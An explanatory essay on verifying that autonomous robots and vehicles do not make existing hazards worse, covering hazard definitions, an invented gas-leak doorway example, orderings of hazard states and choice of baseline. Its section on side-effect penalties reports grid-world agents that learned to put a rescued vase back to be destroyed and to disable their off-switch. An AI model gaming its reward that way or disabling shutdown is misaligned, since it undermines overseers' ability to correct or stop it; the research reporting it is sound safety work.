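# Verifying that an autonomous system does not make existing hazards worse

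## Hazards, choices and formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. For an autonomous system, one whose software makes decisions without a human in control, the requirement is usually a safety property, which states that some bad condition never occurs. This works well when the system starts in a safe situation and can stay in one, but badly when the danger exists before the system acts, as when a robot enters a building with a gas leak, an aircraft is already on a collision course, or a car comes upon an injured person in the road. There may be no action that removes the danger, but engineers can still require that the system's own choice not make the situation worse.

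To check by computer that an autonomous system does not make existing hazards worse, engineers need a measure of how bad a situation is and a baseline to compare it with. They first need to agree on what a hazard is, and the standards and handbooks differ on this more than one might expect.

### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For example, a leaking gas pipe is a hazard, the ignition of the gas is a hazardous event, and a resulting burn is a harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), on machinery, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a potential source of injury or damage to health. It also defines an exposed person as anyone wholly or partly inside the zone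 where a machine puts health or safety at risk.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. A robot can therefore change the risk from a gas leak without affecting the leak itself, for instance by getting out of somebody's way. The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the British product safety regulator, defines risk slightly differently, as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it causes harm. The word "level" matters because a hazard can only get worse if it comes in degrees.

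An existing hazard is one that is already present when the system makes its choice, whatever caused it. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method of hazard analysis, defines hazards more narrowly, as states of the system under design that lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) excludes external conditions that the designer cannot control. In its example of a nuclear power plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not. This definition suits the plant's designers, who cannot control the wind. It is less useful to someone designing a robot to work in the plant after a release, because the release is external to the robot and the definition therefore excludes the main hazard the designer has to consider.

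In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model accidents involving autonomous vehicles. They define a road hazard as a temporary state of the environment, such as heavy traffic or a car braking ahead, that arises whether or not the vehicle's sensors detect it. A hazard doesn't always lead to an accident. Some hazards that the vehicle misses resolve themselves, while others end in a collision even though the vehicle detected them, as when another car cuts in too close. The outcome is therefore poor evidence of whether the vehicle chose well.

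Most safety analysis of automated driving starts with the vehicle rather than with an existing hazard. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of events that begins with a flaw in the vehicle. A collision with a pedestrian is a latent hazard whenever a car drives in traffic. It becomes a concrete hazard if the car behaves hazardously near a pedestrian, for example by failing to slow down. When a hazard already exists, part of this chain has happened before the system becomes involved.

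### A robot in a doorway

A small invented example makes the rest easier to follow. An inspection robot stands in a doorway beside a leaking gas pipe. The doorway is a worker's exit, and the worker is still inside. Two numbers describe the situation:

- The gas level runs from 0 (no leak) to 3 (the worst case, which here includes a leak that has caught fire). It is now 2.
- The exit is either blocked (1) or clear (0). With the robot standing in it, it is now 1.

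The present state is therefore (2,1). The leak is external to the robot and the obstacle in the doorway is the robot itself, but both count as existing hazards because they are already there when the robot chooses.

The system can take four actions. It has to leave the doorway to reach the valve, so closing the valve also clears the exit.

| Action | What happens | Next state | Probability of injury |
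|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The robot stays where it is | (2,1) | 0.10 |
| Back out | The robot leaves the doorway | (2,0) | 0.06 |
| Drive past | The robot passes the pipe without a spark | (2,0) | 0.16 for the action as a whole |
| | The robot strikes a spark | (3,0) | |
| Close the valve | The valve is sound (probability 0.9) | (1,0) | 0.04 |
| | The valve is corroded (probability 0.1) | (3,0) | 0.50 |

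For closing the valve, the overall probability of injury is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.036 + 0.050 = 0.086. These figures are invented for illustration and support no conclusions about real gas leaks. The example also treats every injury as equally severe, so comparing risks only requires comparing probabilities.

The actions affect risk in different ways. Backing out does nothing about the gas but gives the worker a better chance of avoiding harm. Closing a sound valve reduces the hazard itself. Closing the corroded valve is an example of what ISO/IEC tell drafters to watch for, a measure against one risk that creates another, intolerable one.

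### States, runs and two words for time

The table describes a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one or more initial states, and a set of transitions. Each transition leads from one state to another and is labelled with the name of an action. There are eight states because there are four gas levels and two conditions of the exit. Six transitions leave (2,1), one for each row of the table. An action can have several results, as driving past does, and a guarantee has to cover all of them.

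A run is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which each state has a transition to the next. The example covers a single choice, so after the first step a run stays in the state it has reached.

Popov and colleagues use the same kind of structure for real driving, with probabilities added. Their model has eight main states, according to whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and braking for a hazard or not. They estimated the rates of transition between these states from recordings of human drivers. In principle there are 56 possible transitions, but some never happen. For example, a car that is driving slowly and braking does not go straight to driving fast. An accident is an absorbing state, which means that no transition leads out of it.

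Temporal logic makes it possible to state requirements on runs. Two of its operators are enough for now:

- "Always p", written G p, is true of a run if p holds in every one of its states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
- "Next p", written X p, is true of a run if p holds in s₁.

The operators can be combined. For example, G (blocked → X clear) requires that whenever the exit is blocked, it is clear one step later. Backing out satisfies this property, but holding does not. A system satisfies a property if all its runs do. The difficulty with existing hazards begins with the fact that "always" includes the present moment, s₀.

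### What the tools take in and give back

A model checker takes a model, usually some form of finite-state machine, and a property, usually in temporal logic, and explores every state the model can reach. If the property holds throughout, the checker confirms it. If not, it typically returns a counterexample, which is a run on which the property fails. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) gives the example of Webster and colleagues, who checked the decision-making program of a pilotless aircraft against the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air, which human pilots must obey. Some model checkers also accept probabilities, and could work with the last column of the table above.

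The main attraction of the process is that it is automatic, but its main weakness is state-space explosion. The number of states grows so fast with the size of the model that no computer can check them all. The doorway has eight states, so a building with ten such doorways, each with its own pipe and exit, has 8¹⁰, or slightly more than a billion.

A theorem prover takes a set of formulas describing the system and a claim the user wants to establish. It constructs a proof that the claim follows from the formulas, or checks one that the user supplies. Because it does not go through the states one by one, it can deal with infinitely many of them. The gas level could be a real number instead of one of four grades, and a robot could have a continuous position and speed. Theorem proving requires labour and expertise, though less labour than it used to. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a ground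 rover does not collide with obstacles, and Luckcuck reports that their prover carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically.

A counterexample from a model checker shows that the model violates the property, but a theorem prover's failure to find a proof leaves the question open, since the claim may be false or the search may have been too weak. Either way, the result concerns a model, which may differ from the real surroundings, a difference Luckcuck calls the reality gap.

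### Why "always not bad" fails

Engineers commonly obtain a safety requirement by negating a hazard. In Leveson and Thomas's method, for example, the hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes the constraint that aircraft must satisfy minimum separation. In temporal logic, the requirement has the form G ¬bad, meaning "always not bad". This is a good requirement for an aircraft that starts out well clear of all the others.

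In the robot example, let "bad" mean a gas level of 2 or more. The present state, (2,1), is already bad, and "always" includes the present state, so G ¬bad is false on every run. The model checker returns the same single-state counterexample for a robot that shuts a sound valve and for one that strikes a spark on its way past the pipe, because the property fails before either robot moves. The property therefore cannot distinguish a good controller from a bad one, since every possible controller violates it.

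Two other definitions of "bad" also have problems. If "bad" means gas level 3, the property separates the actions, since holding and backing out cannot lead to level 3 and the other two can. But it treats holding and backing out alike, although one of them leaves the worker's exit blocked, and it does not count bringing the gas down to 1 as an improvement. If the level is already 3 when the robot arrives, all four actions fail. If "bad" means an injury to the worker, all four fail again, because none of the probabilities in the table is zero and so each action has some run that includes an injury.

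Settling for less than perfect safety does not help either. Nolte and colleagues distinguish absolute safety, the complete absence of risk, from relative safety, which accepts risk up to some limit. ISO/IEC defines safety in the relative sense, as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. But an existing hazard may exceed any reasonable limit before the robot acts. If the tolerable probability of injury were 0.001, the probability after even closing a valve known to be sound, 0.04, would be 40 times the limit.

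The usual workaround is to assume that the system does not start in a bad state. One way is to restrict the initial states to those with a gas level of 0 or 1, but this excludes the situation that matters. Another is to write the assumption into the property as ¬bad → G ¬bad, which means that if things are not bad now, they never will be. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The "if" part is false in (2,1), so the property is vacuously true on every run from that state, including the one with the spark. The tool therefore reports a success that has no bearing on the leak.

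This can happen without carelessness because the assumption is built into ordinary methods. A common way to prove G ¬bad is by induction, showing that no initial state is bad and that no transition leads from a state that is not bad to one that is. The second condition does not restrict transitions that start in a bad state, so the robot can do anything from (2,1) without violating it.

Task specifications can also fail to cover hazards that are already present. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck et al., 2021) recommends that developers write down what each task assumes before it starts and what it guarantees afterwards. If a driving task assumes that no gas is present, its guarantee no longer applies when the robot reaches a doorway where there is gas. The white paper also recommends demonstrating that a robot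 operates as specified "in the absence of potential hazards", which is a sensible first test, but developers need to test with hazards present too. It says people should come near a robot only after a demonstration that it cannot harm them under any circumstance. That rule is reasonable for deciding when to let workers into a room, but it does not address the risk to a worker who is already in the room behind the robot.

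Engineers also write requirements for the case where the hazard has already occurred. Leveson and Thomas use a separate form for these, which says that the system must prevent or minimise the loss if the hazard occurs. For example, if aircraft are already too close, the system must detect the violation and take measures to prevent a collision. A requirement of this form applies to the doorway, but it includes no test of whether the measures themselves add to the danger. It also gives no standard for comparing one attempt with another when the loss cannot be prevented.

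Often the measure is to stop. In an example from Luckcuck, a model checker verified at the design stage that an autonomous vehicle always keeps a safe distance from other vehicles. During operation, a monitor compares the real surroundings with the model, and the system switches to a safe-stop mode if another vehicle is closer than the safe distance. Stopping may well be right on a road, but a robot that stops in the doorway has chosen Hold, which keeps the exit blocked and carries a 0.10 probability of injury. The requirement therefore has to cover stopping as well as the other actions.

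## How to measure whether a hazard has become worse

A requirement that covers stopping as well as acting needs scales that measure whether each action left the situation better or worse than the robot found it. The doorway example has two, the gas level and the state of the exit. Real hazards usually need more because they can grow in several ways.

### The ways a hazard can grow

A hazard becomes worse when the possible harm becomes more severe, as when leaking gas catches fire. It also becomes worse when the harm becomes more probable because dangerous events happen more often, exposure lasts longer or escape becomes harder. For example, near a leaking gas pipe, a robot with a worn wheel strikes sparks more often, a slow robot spends ten minutes beside the pipe instead of two, and a robot in the doorway blocks a worker's escape.

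The number of people exposed also matters, since a leak that threatens one worker is a smaller hazard than the same leak in a full canteen. Reversibility matters too. A robot that holds its position can still back out a minute later, but a robot that has started a fire cannot undo it. Irreversibility is a serious drawback when the robot has poor information, because the robot cannot correct a mistake after learning more.

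Engineers don't have to give each of these its own scale. If they already have a single figure for risk, longer exposure raises it, so a separate exposure scale would count the same increase twice. But a risk figure requires probabilities, which are often unknown, while separate scales only require someone to say which of two levels is higher.

The same scheme covers a new hazard, which appears as a component rising from zero. Suppose the robot's battery can overheat, and the engineers add a third number for it, so that the present state becomes (2,1,0). If closing the valve overheats the battery, the next state is (1,0,1), and the third component has risen. The engineers therefore do not need a separate rule against creating new hazards, provided they included a component for each one beforehand.

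### An order on hazard states

A hazard state is a list of numbers h = (h₁, …, hₙ), one for each component, where higher numbers are worse. State h is no worse than state k, written h ≤ k, if hᵢ ≤ kᵢ for every i. State h is better than k if h ≤ k and at least one component is lower. In the doorway, (2,0) is better than (2,1) because the gas is the same and the exit is clear.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) uses what mathematicians call the product order to compare courses of action for self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among them, and each rule has a score for how badly a course of action violates it. Where two rules have equal rank, one course of action is at least as good as another only if it scores no higher on either rule.

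The product order is a partial order, so it leaves some pairs of states unranked. In (2,1) the robot blocks the exit, and in (3,0) it has struck a spark on its way out. The gas is worse in the second state and the exit is worse in the first, so the two states are incomparable. In the doorway example, 6 of the 28 possible pairs are incomparable. The proportion grows quickly with the number of hazards. For two states picked at random from a building with ten such doorways, the chance that they are comparable is only about one in a thousand. The states before and after a real robot's action are comparable more often than that, because one action usually changes only a few components.

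Censi and colleagues regard incomparability as useful. In one of their examples, an obstacle lies in a car's lane, and the car can either squeeze past it within the lane or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. If the rulebook does not rank lane-keeping against clearance, the two manoeuvres are incomparable and the planner's designers may choose either. A verifier, however, has to pass or fail each move. Under the definition above, a move to an incomparable state fails because at least one component has increased. There is good reason for this strictness when the components concern different people, since a clear exit for one worker does not compensate another for a fire.

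### Weighted sums and strict priorities

Engineers who want to rank every pair of states usually do one of two things. The first is to multiply each component by a weight and add the results. If each grade of gas counts as 1 and each blocked exit counts as w, then (3,0) scores 3 and (2,1) scores 2 + w, so the spark counts as no worse whenever w is at least 1. The physical situation is the same for every w, so the verdict depends on how heavily someone chose to weight exits relative to gas.

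Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, object that suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios and that people easily misread them. They also point out that some reasonable compromises don't have the lowest weighted sum under any weights. For example, two leaks might each be graded from 0 to 3, where 3 means fire, and three options might lead to grades of (3,0), (0,3) and (2,2). With weights a and b, the third option scores 2(a + b). The lower-scoring of the other two scores at most 1.5(a + b), so no positive weights select the third option, which is the only one without a fire.

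Minimising a weighted sum of risks can also raise one party's risk to lower another's. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated an automated vehicle in 683 traffic scenarios, defining risk as the expected severity of a collision. They compared a planner that minimised only the vehicle's own risk with one that minimised the average of the vehicle's risk and that of other road users. The second planner cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The two results are incomparable under the product order, although most people would probably call the second an improvement. The percentages should be read with some caution because the simulated road users did not react to the vehicle, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those users were about its movements.

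The other remedy is a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. The most important component determines which of two states is better, and the next one counts only if there is a tie. For example, (2,1) is better than (3,0) if gas comes first, but worse if the exit does.

Somebody has to choose the ranking. Censi and colleagues suggest that it should ideally be set by nationwide regulation, after public debate. The ranking can be based on liability and have little to do with the amount of harm. In another of their examples, a car cannot stop before an obstacle, and swerving would take it into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks collisions for which the car is at fault as worse than other collisions, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

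The main objection to strict priority is that it gives too much weight to small differences. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the assumption as being that an infinitesimal gain in the first objective is worth more than a large gain in the second. If the gas level were a real number, a robot that lowered it from 2.00 to 1.99 by parking across the exit would count as having improved matters.

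One way to measure whether a hazard has become worse is to count only the risk above a threshold. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule an acceptable level of risk and compares plans only by how far they exceed it. If q is the risk and γ the threshold, the excess is q − γ when that is positive and zero otherwise. In a simulated motorway merge, the first priority is avoiding collisions, followed by limiting the braking that the merge forces on the vehicle behind, then keeping gaps between vehicles, then comfort. The threshold for forced braking is an average of 2.75 m/s² over the worst tenth of simulated outcomes. The initial plan exceeded it by 0.28 m/s². Once the algorithm had found a plan under the threshold, it moved on to improving gaps and comfort, even though some other plans required less braking.

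Minimising the excess over a threshold works well for a merge that can meet its thresholds, but less well for an existing hazard. If no available action brings the gas under its threshold, minimising the excess is the same as minimising the gas, and the objection about 2.00 and 1.99 still applies fully. Below the threshold, a robot could raise a risk from almost nothing to just under the limit while its excess stayed at zero. Thresholds therefore suit a requirement to keep risk acceptable better than a requirement not to increase it.

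Grading the components also deals with small differences, since two gas levels in the same grade count as a tie, and it makes the calculation easier. In the doorway example, the score 2 × gas + exit gives the eight states the values 0 to 7, ordered by gas first and then by exit. Halder and colleagues use the same idea on a larger scale. They sort each violation into grades and pack the grades into one binary number, so that an ordinary optimiser can handle a priority order. Without grades, no weight on gas guarantees this order, because for any weight W, a difference in gas smaller than 1/W counts for less than a blocked exit.

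Planners nevertheless often imitate priorities with weights of very different sizes. For convex problems, in which any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted, *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) gives the exact geometric condition under which such weights lead to the same best plan as the priority order. The result covers only the best plan, so a verifier cannot rely on it to compare two arbitrary plans when neither is the best.

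For verification, the product order has a considerable advantage over both remedies. If no component is higher, then the weighted sum is no higher for any positive weights, and the state is no worse under any ranking of the components. A proof that an action makes no component worse therefore remains valid whatever weights or priorities people later agree on, but fewer actions pass this test than would pass under either remedy.

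### Four readings over time

So far each action has led to a single next state. Many real actions take several steps, and the hazard may rise before it falls. Let h₀, h₁, …, h_T be the levels of one component along a run, from the present to the last step considered. "Does not worsen" can then mean at least four things:

- **No rise:** hₜ₊₁ ≤ hₜ at every step.
- **No peak:** hₜ ≤ h₀ at every step.
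- **End level:** h_T ≤ h₀.
- **Total:** h₀ + h₁ + … + h_T is no larger than the same sum in a baseline run, for example one in which the robot waits.

With several components, the condition has to hold for each.

No rise implies no peak, because if the level never increases from one step to the next, then hₜ ≤ hₜ₋₁ ≤ … ≤ h₀ at every step t. No peak implies the end-level condition, because it covers every step, including the last. Neither implication works in reverse, as the runs below show. The baseline is waiting, with levels 2, 2, 2, 2 and a total of 8.

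| Run | No rise | No peak | End level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | passes | passes | passes | 8, passes |
| 2, 1, 2, 2 | fails | passes | passes | 7, passes |
| 2, 3, 1, 0 | fails | fails | passes | 6, passes |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | fails | fails | passes | 10, fails |
| 2, 0, 0, 3 | fails | fails | fails | 5, passes |

The last two rows show that a system can pass on the end level and fail on the total, or the reverse. If the hazard would have stayed at its starting level without the system, keeping it from ever rising above that level guarantees that the total is no larger than the baseline total, because the hazard is never above the baseline at any step. This guarantee no longer holds if the hazard would have faded on its own. For example, if the leak would have run 2, 1, 0, 0 without the robot, a robot that kept it at 2 would pass the first three conditions but have a total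 of 8, compared with 3 for the baseline.

The run 2, 3, 1, 0 represents a repair in which the robot has to open a damaged coupling fully before it can seal it, so more gas escapes for one step and then the leak stops. Forbidding any rise or any peak rules out this repair and leaves the gas at 2 indefinitely. Judging by the end level or the total permits it. The right measure depends on how the gas causes harm. If it is a poison that harms people by accumulated dose, the total is the natural measure. If it explodes above a certain concentration, the one step at level 3 may be all that matters, because the gas could explode before the leak is sealed.

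The total also depends on the values given to the levels and the length of the run. Adding grades assumes that level 3 is three times as bad as level 1. If level 3 is given the value x instead, the repair totals 3 + x, which is better than waiting's total of 8 only if x is below 5. After two steps, the repair totals 5 and waiting totals 4. Both total 6 after three steps, and the repair has the lower total only after the fourth.

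Published measures differ in the same way. Wongpiromsarn scores each rule by its worst moment in a five-second merge, which is a peak measure. Tolksdorf and colleagues add up risk over the planning period and let the user choose how much to discount later moments. Discounting can change whether the repair scores better than waiting, because the repair's harm comes before its benefit. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the repair and waiting both score exactly 3.75, and with any steeper discount the repair scores worse. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a breach of a speed limit by its duration, or by its duration multiplied by the largest excess speed.

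### Braking, dilution and waiting

An automated car that brakes for a pedestrian with a lorry close behind lowers the risk to the pedestrian but raises the risk of a rear collision, so the result is incomparable with the starting state. A finer measure sometimes helps, such as scoring the rear hazard by how hard the following vehicle has to brake, an approach suggested by Wongpiromsarn's rule on forced braking. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s, 10 metres apart, and the lorry driver takes one second to react. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 14 metres, and the lorry must brake at about 12.4 m/s² to avoid it, roughly twice the limit for the vehicle behind in Wongpiromsarn's simulation. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 28 metres, and the lorry needs only about 4.9 m/s². Gentle braking therefore avoids both collisions if the pedestrian is 30 metres away, but at 15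 metres only hard braking stops the car in time, and no choice of scale removes the conflict.

Wongpiromsarn gives front and rear collisions equal rank and combines them by taking the larger violation. For the car and the lorry, this would allow a small rise at the rear in exchange for a large fall at the front, which seems sensible. But the combined score also stays the same when the smaller violation rises without exceeding the larger, such as when the front stays at 3 while the rear goes from 1 to 3.

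Diluting a toxic gas can lower the risk to people already exposed while exposing others. Suppose ten people in a room each have a 0.30 probability of injury, and a robot can switch on a fan that spreads the gas through a building with a hundred people, including these ten. If everyone's probability of injury becomes 0.02, the expected number of injuries falls from 3 to 2. If it becomes 0.04, the expected number rises to 4, although the highest individual risk is still far lower than before. When each person's risk is a separate component, switching on the fan fails the test in both cases, because the risk to the other ninety people rises from zero. It passes if the gas becomes too thin to injure anyone, since their risk then stays at zero.

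Traffic may build up behind a car that waits for a stopped vehicle, even though waiting seems cautious. Suppose the hazard to the people in the queue runs 1, 1, 2, 3 while the car waits, and 1, 2, 0, 0 if it pulls out and passes. Waiting fails the conditions on rises, peaks and end level, even though the car has done nothing. Passing also fails the conditions on rises and peaks, but it meets those on end level and total hazard, with a total of 3 compared with 7 for waiting. Whether the rise during the wait counts against the car depends on which baseline is used.

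Some experts regard hesitation as a source of risk. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, in fields including motion planning, human factors, ethics and law. One, a researcher in ethics and human–AI interaction, said that staying behind a vehicle may carry little risk at first, but prolonged hesitation can make unsafe conditions more likely as the traffic changes.

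The interviewees also watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines prohibited overtaking, but the opposite lane was empty. Two experts argued that failing to overtake could itself increase risk by disrupting traffic. Only the one specialist in law said explicitly that the car should stay behind. Others cited safety as a reason to expect it to stay behind, so experts used safety to support both choices. The interviewers recruited through their own contacts and referrals, and did not measure risk. The interviews are good evidence that specialists take hesitation seriously, but they don't show how fast the danger grows.

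### Not worsening, being safe, minimising risk and doing no harm

These phrases describe different requirements, though engineers and regulators sometimes use them interchangeably. An action can meet one requirement while failing another.

A robot that holds its position in the doorway does not worsen the present state, which stays at (2,1), but it is still unsafe because the probability of injury is 0.10 and any tolerable limit would be far lower. Conversely, a robot in a quiet warehouse might double the probability of injury from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and still be safe under a limit of 0.001.

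German rules on automated driving combine a relative requirement with an absolute one. Nolte and colleagues quote a provision that such vehicles must neither "negatively impact road traffic safety or traffic flow" nor endanger life and limb, and they interpret it as requiring the complete absence of risk. That is a fair reading of the requirement not to endanger life and limb. The requirement not to negatively impact safety, taken alone, is relative, so a car could satisfy it on a dangerous road by not making the road more dangerous.

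Minimising risk is different from not worsening the state. Holding does not worsen the state, but it does not minimise risk either, because backing out has a lower probability of injury, 0.06. If something behind the robot prevents it from backing out, closing the valve minimises risk because it then has the lowest probability of injury, but the gas goes from 2 to 3 if the valve is corroded. It also matters whose risk the system minimises. Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that a vehicle that minimises its own risk may increase the risk to others.

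Whether the robot has done harm depends on what actually happens to people. If the robot strikes a spark on its way past the pipe and the worker gets out unhurt, it has made the hazard worse but done no harm. If the robot holds its position instead, no component worsens relative to the starting state, but the robot has still done harm if the worker is injured because it was blocking the exit.

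## What the action is compared with

Engineers have to choose a baseline before they can say whether an action worsens a hazard, and the choice often determines the answer. If a robot is already in a doorway, holding its position passes a comparison with the starting state only because that state includes the robot. Holding would look much worse compared with an empty doorway.

### Six baselines for one doorway

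Engineers can compare an action with the state just before it, with doing nothing from then on, with doing nothing for one step, with the course the system had already planned, with a default policy, or with the best action available. In the doorway example, the planned course is to drive past the pipe, and the default policy is a site rule that robots keep exits clear, which here means backing out.

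The first row of the table compares states by gas level and exit, and the other rows compare probabilities of injury. A state has no probability of injury by itself, because that probability depends on what the robot does next. In the first row, an action fails if any of its possible results is worse on either measure.

| Baseline | Level in the baseline | Hold (0.10) | Back out (0.06) | Drive past (0.16) | Close the valve (0.086) |
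|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before the action | (2,1) | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Nothing from now on | 0.10 | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Nothing for one step | 0.10 | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Planned course | 0.16 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Default policy | 0.06 | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Best available action | 0.06 | fails | passes | fails | fails |

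Closing the valve passes when compared with holding, since 0.086 is less than 0.10, but fails when compared with backing out, since 0.086 is more than 0.06. Only the baseline differs between the two comparisons, so a claim that the robot "does not make matters worse" means little without a stated baseline.

Backing out passes in every row, but a robot can't count on having such an action. If the robot can't back out, closing the valve is the least risky choice, yet it still fails when compared with the state before the action.

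### The state before the action

The starting state is the easiest baseline because it requires no prediction. It works when only the system changes its surroundings, but gives wrong results when a hazard changes by itself. If a leak at level 1 would reach 3 within a minute and a robot limits it to 2, the robot has helped but fails the comparison. The car that waits behind a stopped vehicle while a queue builds up fails for the same reason. A robot can also pass when it has done harm, by keeping a hazard at its starting level when it would otherwise have faded.

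The same baseline causes problems in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied penalties meant to stop agents from causing needless damage on the way to a goal. In one of their small grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns its reward by reaching a certain square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it disturbs the dish.

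Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it permanently changes the world from its starting state. With two of the three penalties tested on this baseline, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. The third penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it did not affect the agent's choice. A robot that prevents irreversible changes in this way could stop a firefighter from breaking down a door near a gas leak.

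### Doing nothing

Comparing the action with inaction accounts for hazards that change by themselves. If the leak would have reached 3 anyway, the system passes if it limits the leak to 2. In the sushi world, agents with an inaction baseline left the dish alone, because the person would have eaten it if the agents had done nothing.

Inaction is a poor baseline for a robot that is already part of the hazard. In the doorway, doing nothing means continuing to block the exit, so holding is compared with itself and passes. One remedy, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to Armstrong and Levinstein, is to define inaction as the system never having been switched on. Without the robot, the exit would be clear and the probability of injury would be 0.06, so holding correctly fails.

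This remedy becomes less suitable the longer the system has been at work. In another of the grid worlds, a belt carries a vase towards its end, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline the agent never acts, so the vase breaks. An intact vase then counts as a departure from the baseline, and the penalty applies for as long as the vase survives. With several versions of the penalty, agents learned to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Similarly, a robot that had brought a gas leak down from 3 to 1 could let it return to 3, and the leak would be no worse than if the robot had never come, even if people had since entered the room.

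Stepwise inaction removes the incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, with everything the agent did earlier left in place. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compared the three baselines in five grid worlds. The agent with the starting-state baseline interfered with a moving pallet that it should have left alone, and the agent with the full inaction baseline put the vase back. The agent with the stepwise baseline passed all five tests, but it had a perfect model of its surroundings. A version that learned without a model failed a test in which it should have left its off-switch alone.

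Stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt where it will later break, the vase is still intact one step later, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both cases forward with no further action and compare the results, so that the breakage counts against the step that caused it.

Looking ahead does not help when doing nothing is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the system stops acting at any point. The system is then not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they point out that such a default is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

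The doorway example shows another gap. If the robot parked in the doorway before the leak began, it passed the check because parking created no danger at the time. When the leak starts, staying there is the same as doing nothing, so the robot passes again even though it is trapping the worker.

### Penalties for side effects

The grid-world researchers also had to decide how to measure the distance between an outcome and its baseline. Krakovna and colleagues multiply that distance by a constant β and subtract the resulting penalty from the agent's reward. One simple measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone.

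Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a current state s and baseline state b, the distance is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max{R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0},

where S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. With two vases, each intact or broken, there are four states. All four are reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable and gives a distance of 2/4, and breaking both leaves one and gives 3/4. The measure therefore responds to the amount of damage.

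Turner and colleagues look at goals instead of states, in a method called attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of extra goals and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is doing nothing. The extra goals can be random. The researchers normally used 30, but five were enough to avoid side effects in their tests, probably because a broken vase or a crate stuck in a corner interferes with many goals.

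Because the formula uses an absolute value, it penalises the agent for becoming more capable as well as less capable. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a penalty on losses alone does not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch preserves the agent's ability to pursue its goals. In their tests, the version that penalised only losses did disable the switch.

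This is a serious drawback for existing hazards, because an action that shuts off a leak and opens up new possibilities for the robot can be penalized as much as one that closes them off. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, but it weights every state equally, so a permanent scratch on a wall can count as much as a permanent injury. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from people. Under both methods, a large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty, whereas a safety requirement must define which actions fail. The baselines from this work are therefore easier to use in verification than the penalties.

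### Plans, default policies and the best available action

Comparing an action with the course already planned makes sense when the plan comes from outside the system being checked. A pilot's route, for instance, does not depend on the collision-avoidance software. If the same developer supplies both the plan and the system, a reckless plan makes the alternatives look good. Even holding in the doorway counts as an improvement over driving past the pipe, which has a 0.16 probability of injury.

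A default policy avoids this by fixing the comparison in advance. It can handle the winding road, where the default would be to follow the lane, and the doorway, where the default would be to keep exits clear. But a bad default rule can let a harmful action pass. If the site rule told robots to shut any leaking valve, closing the corroded valve would pass even if that made the hazard worse, because closing it would be the default.

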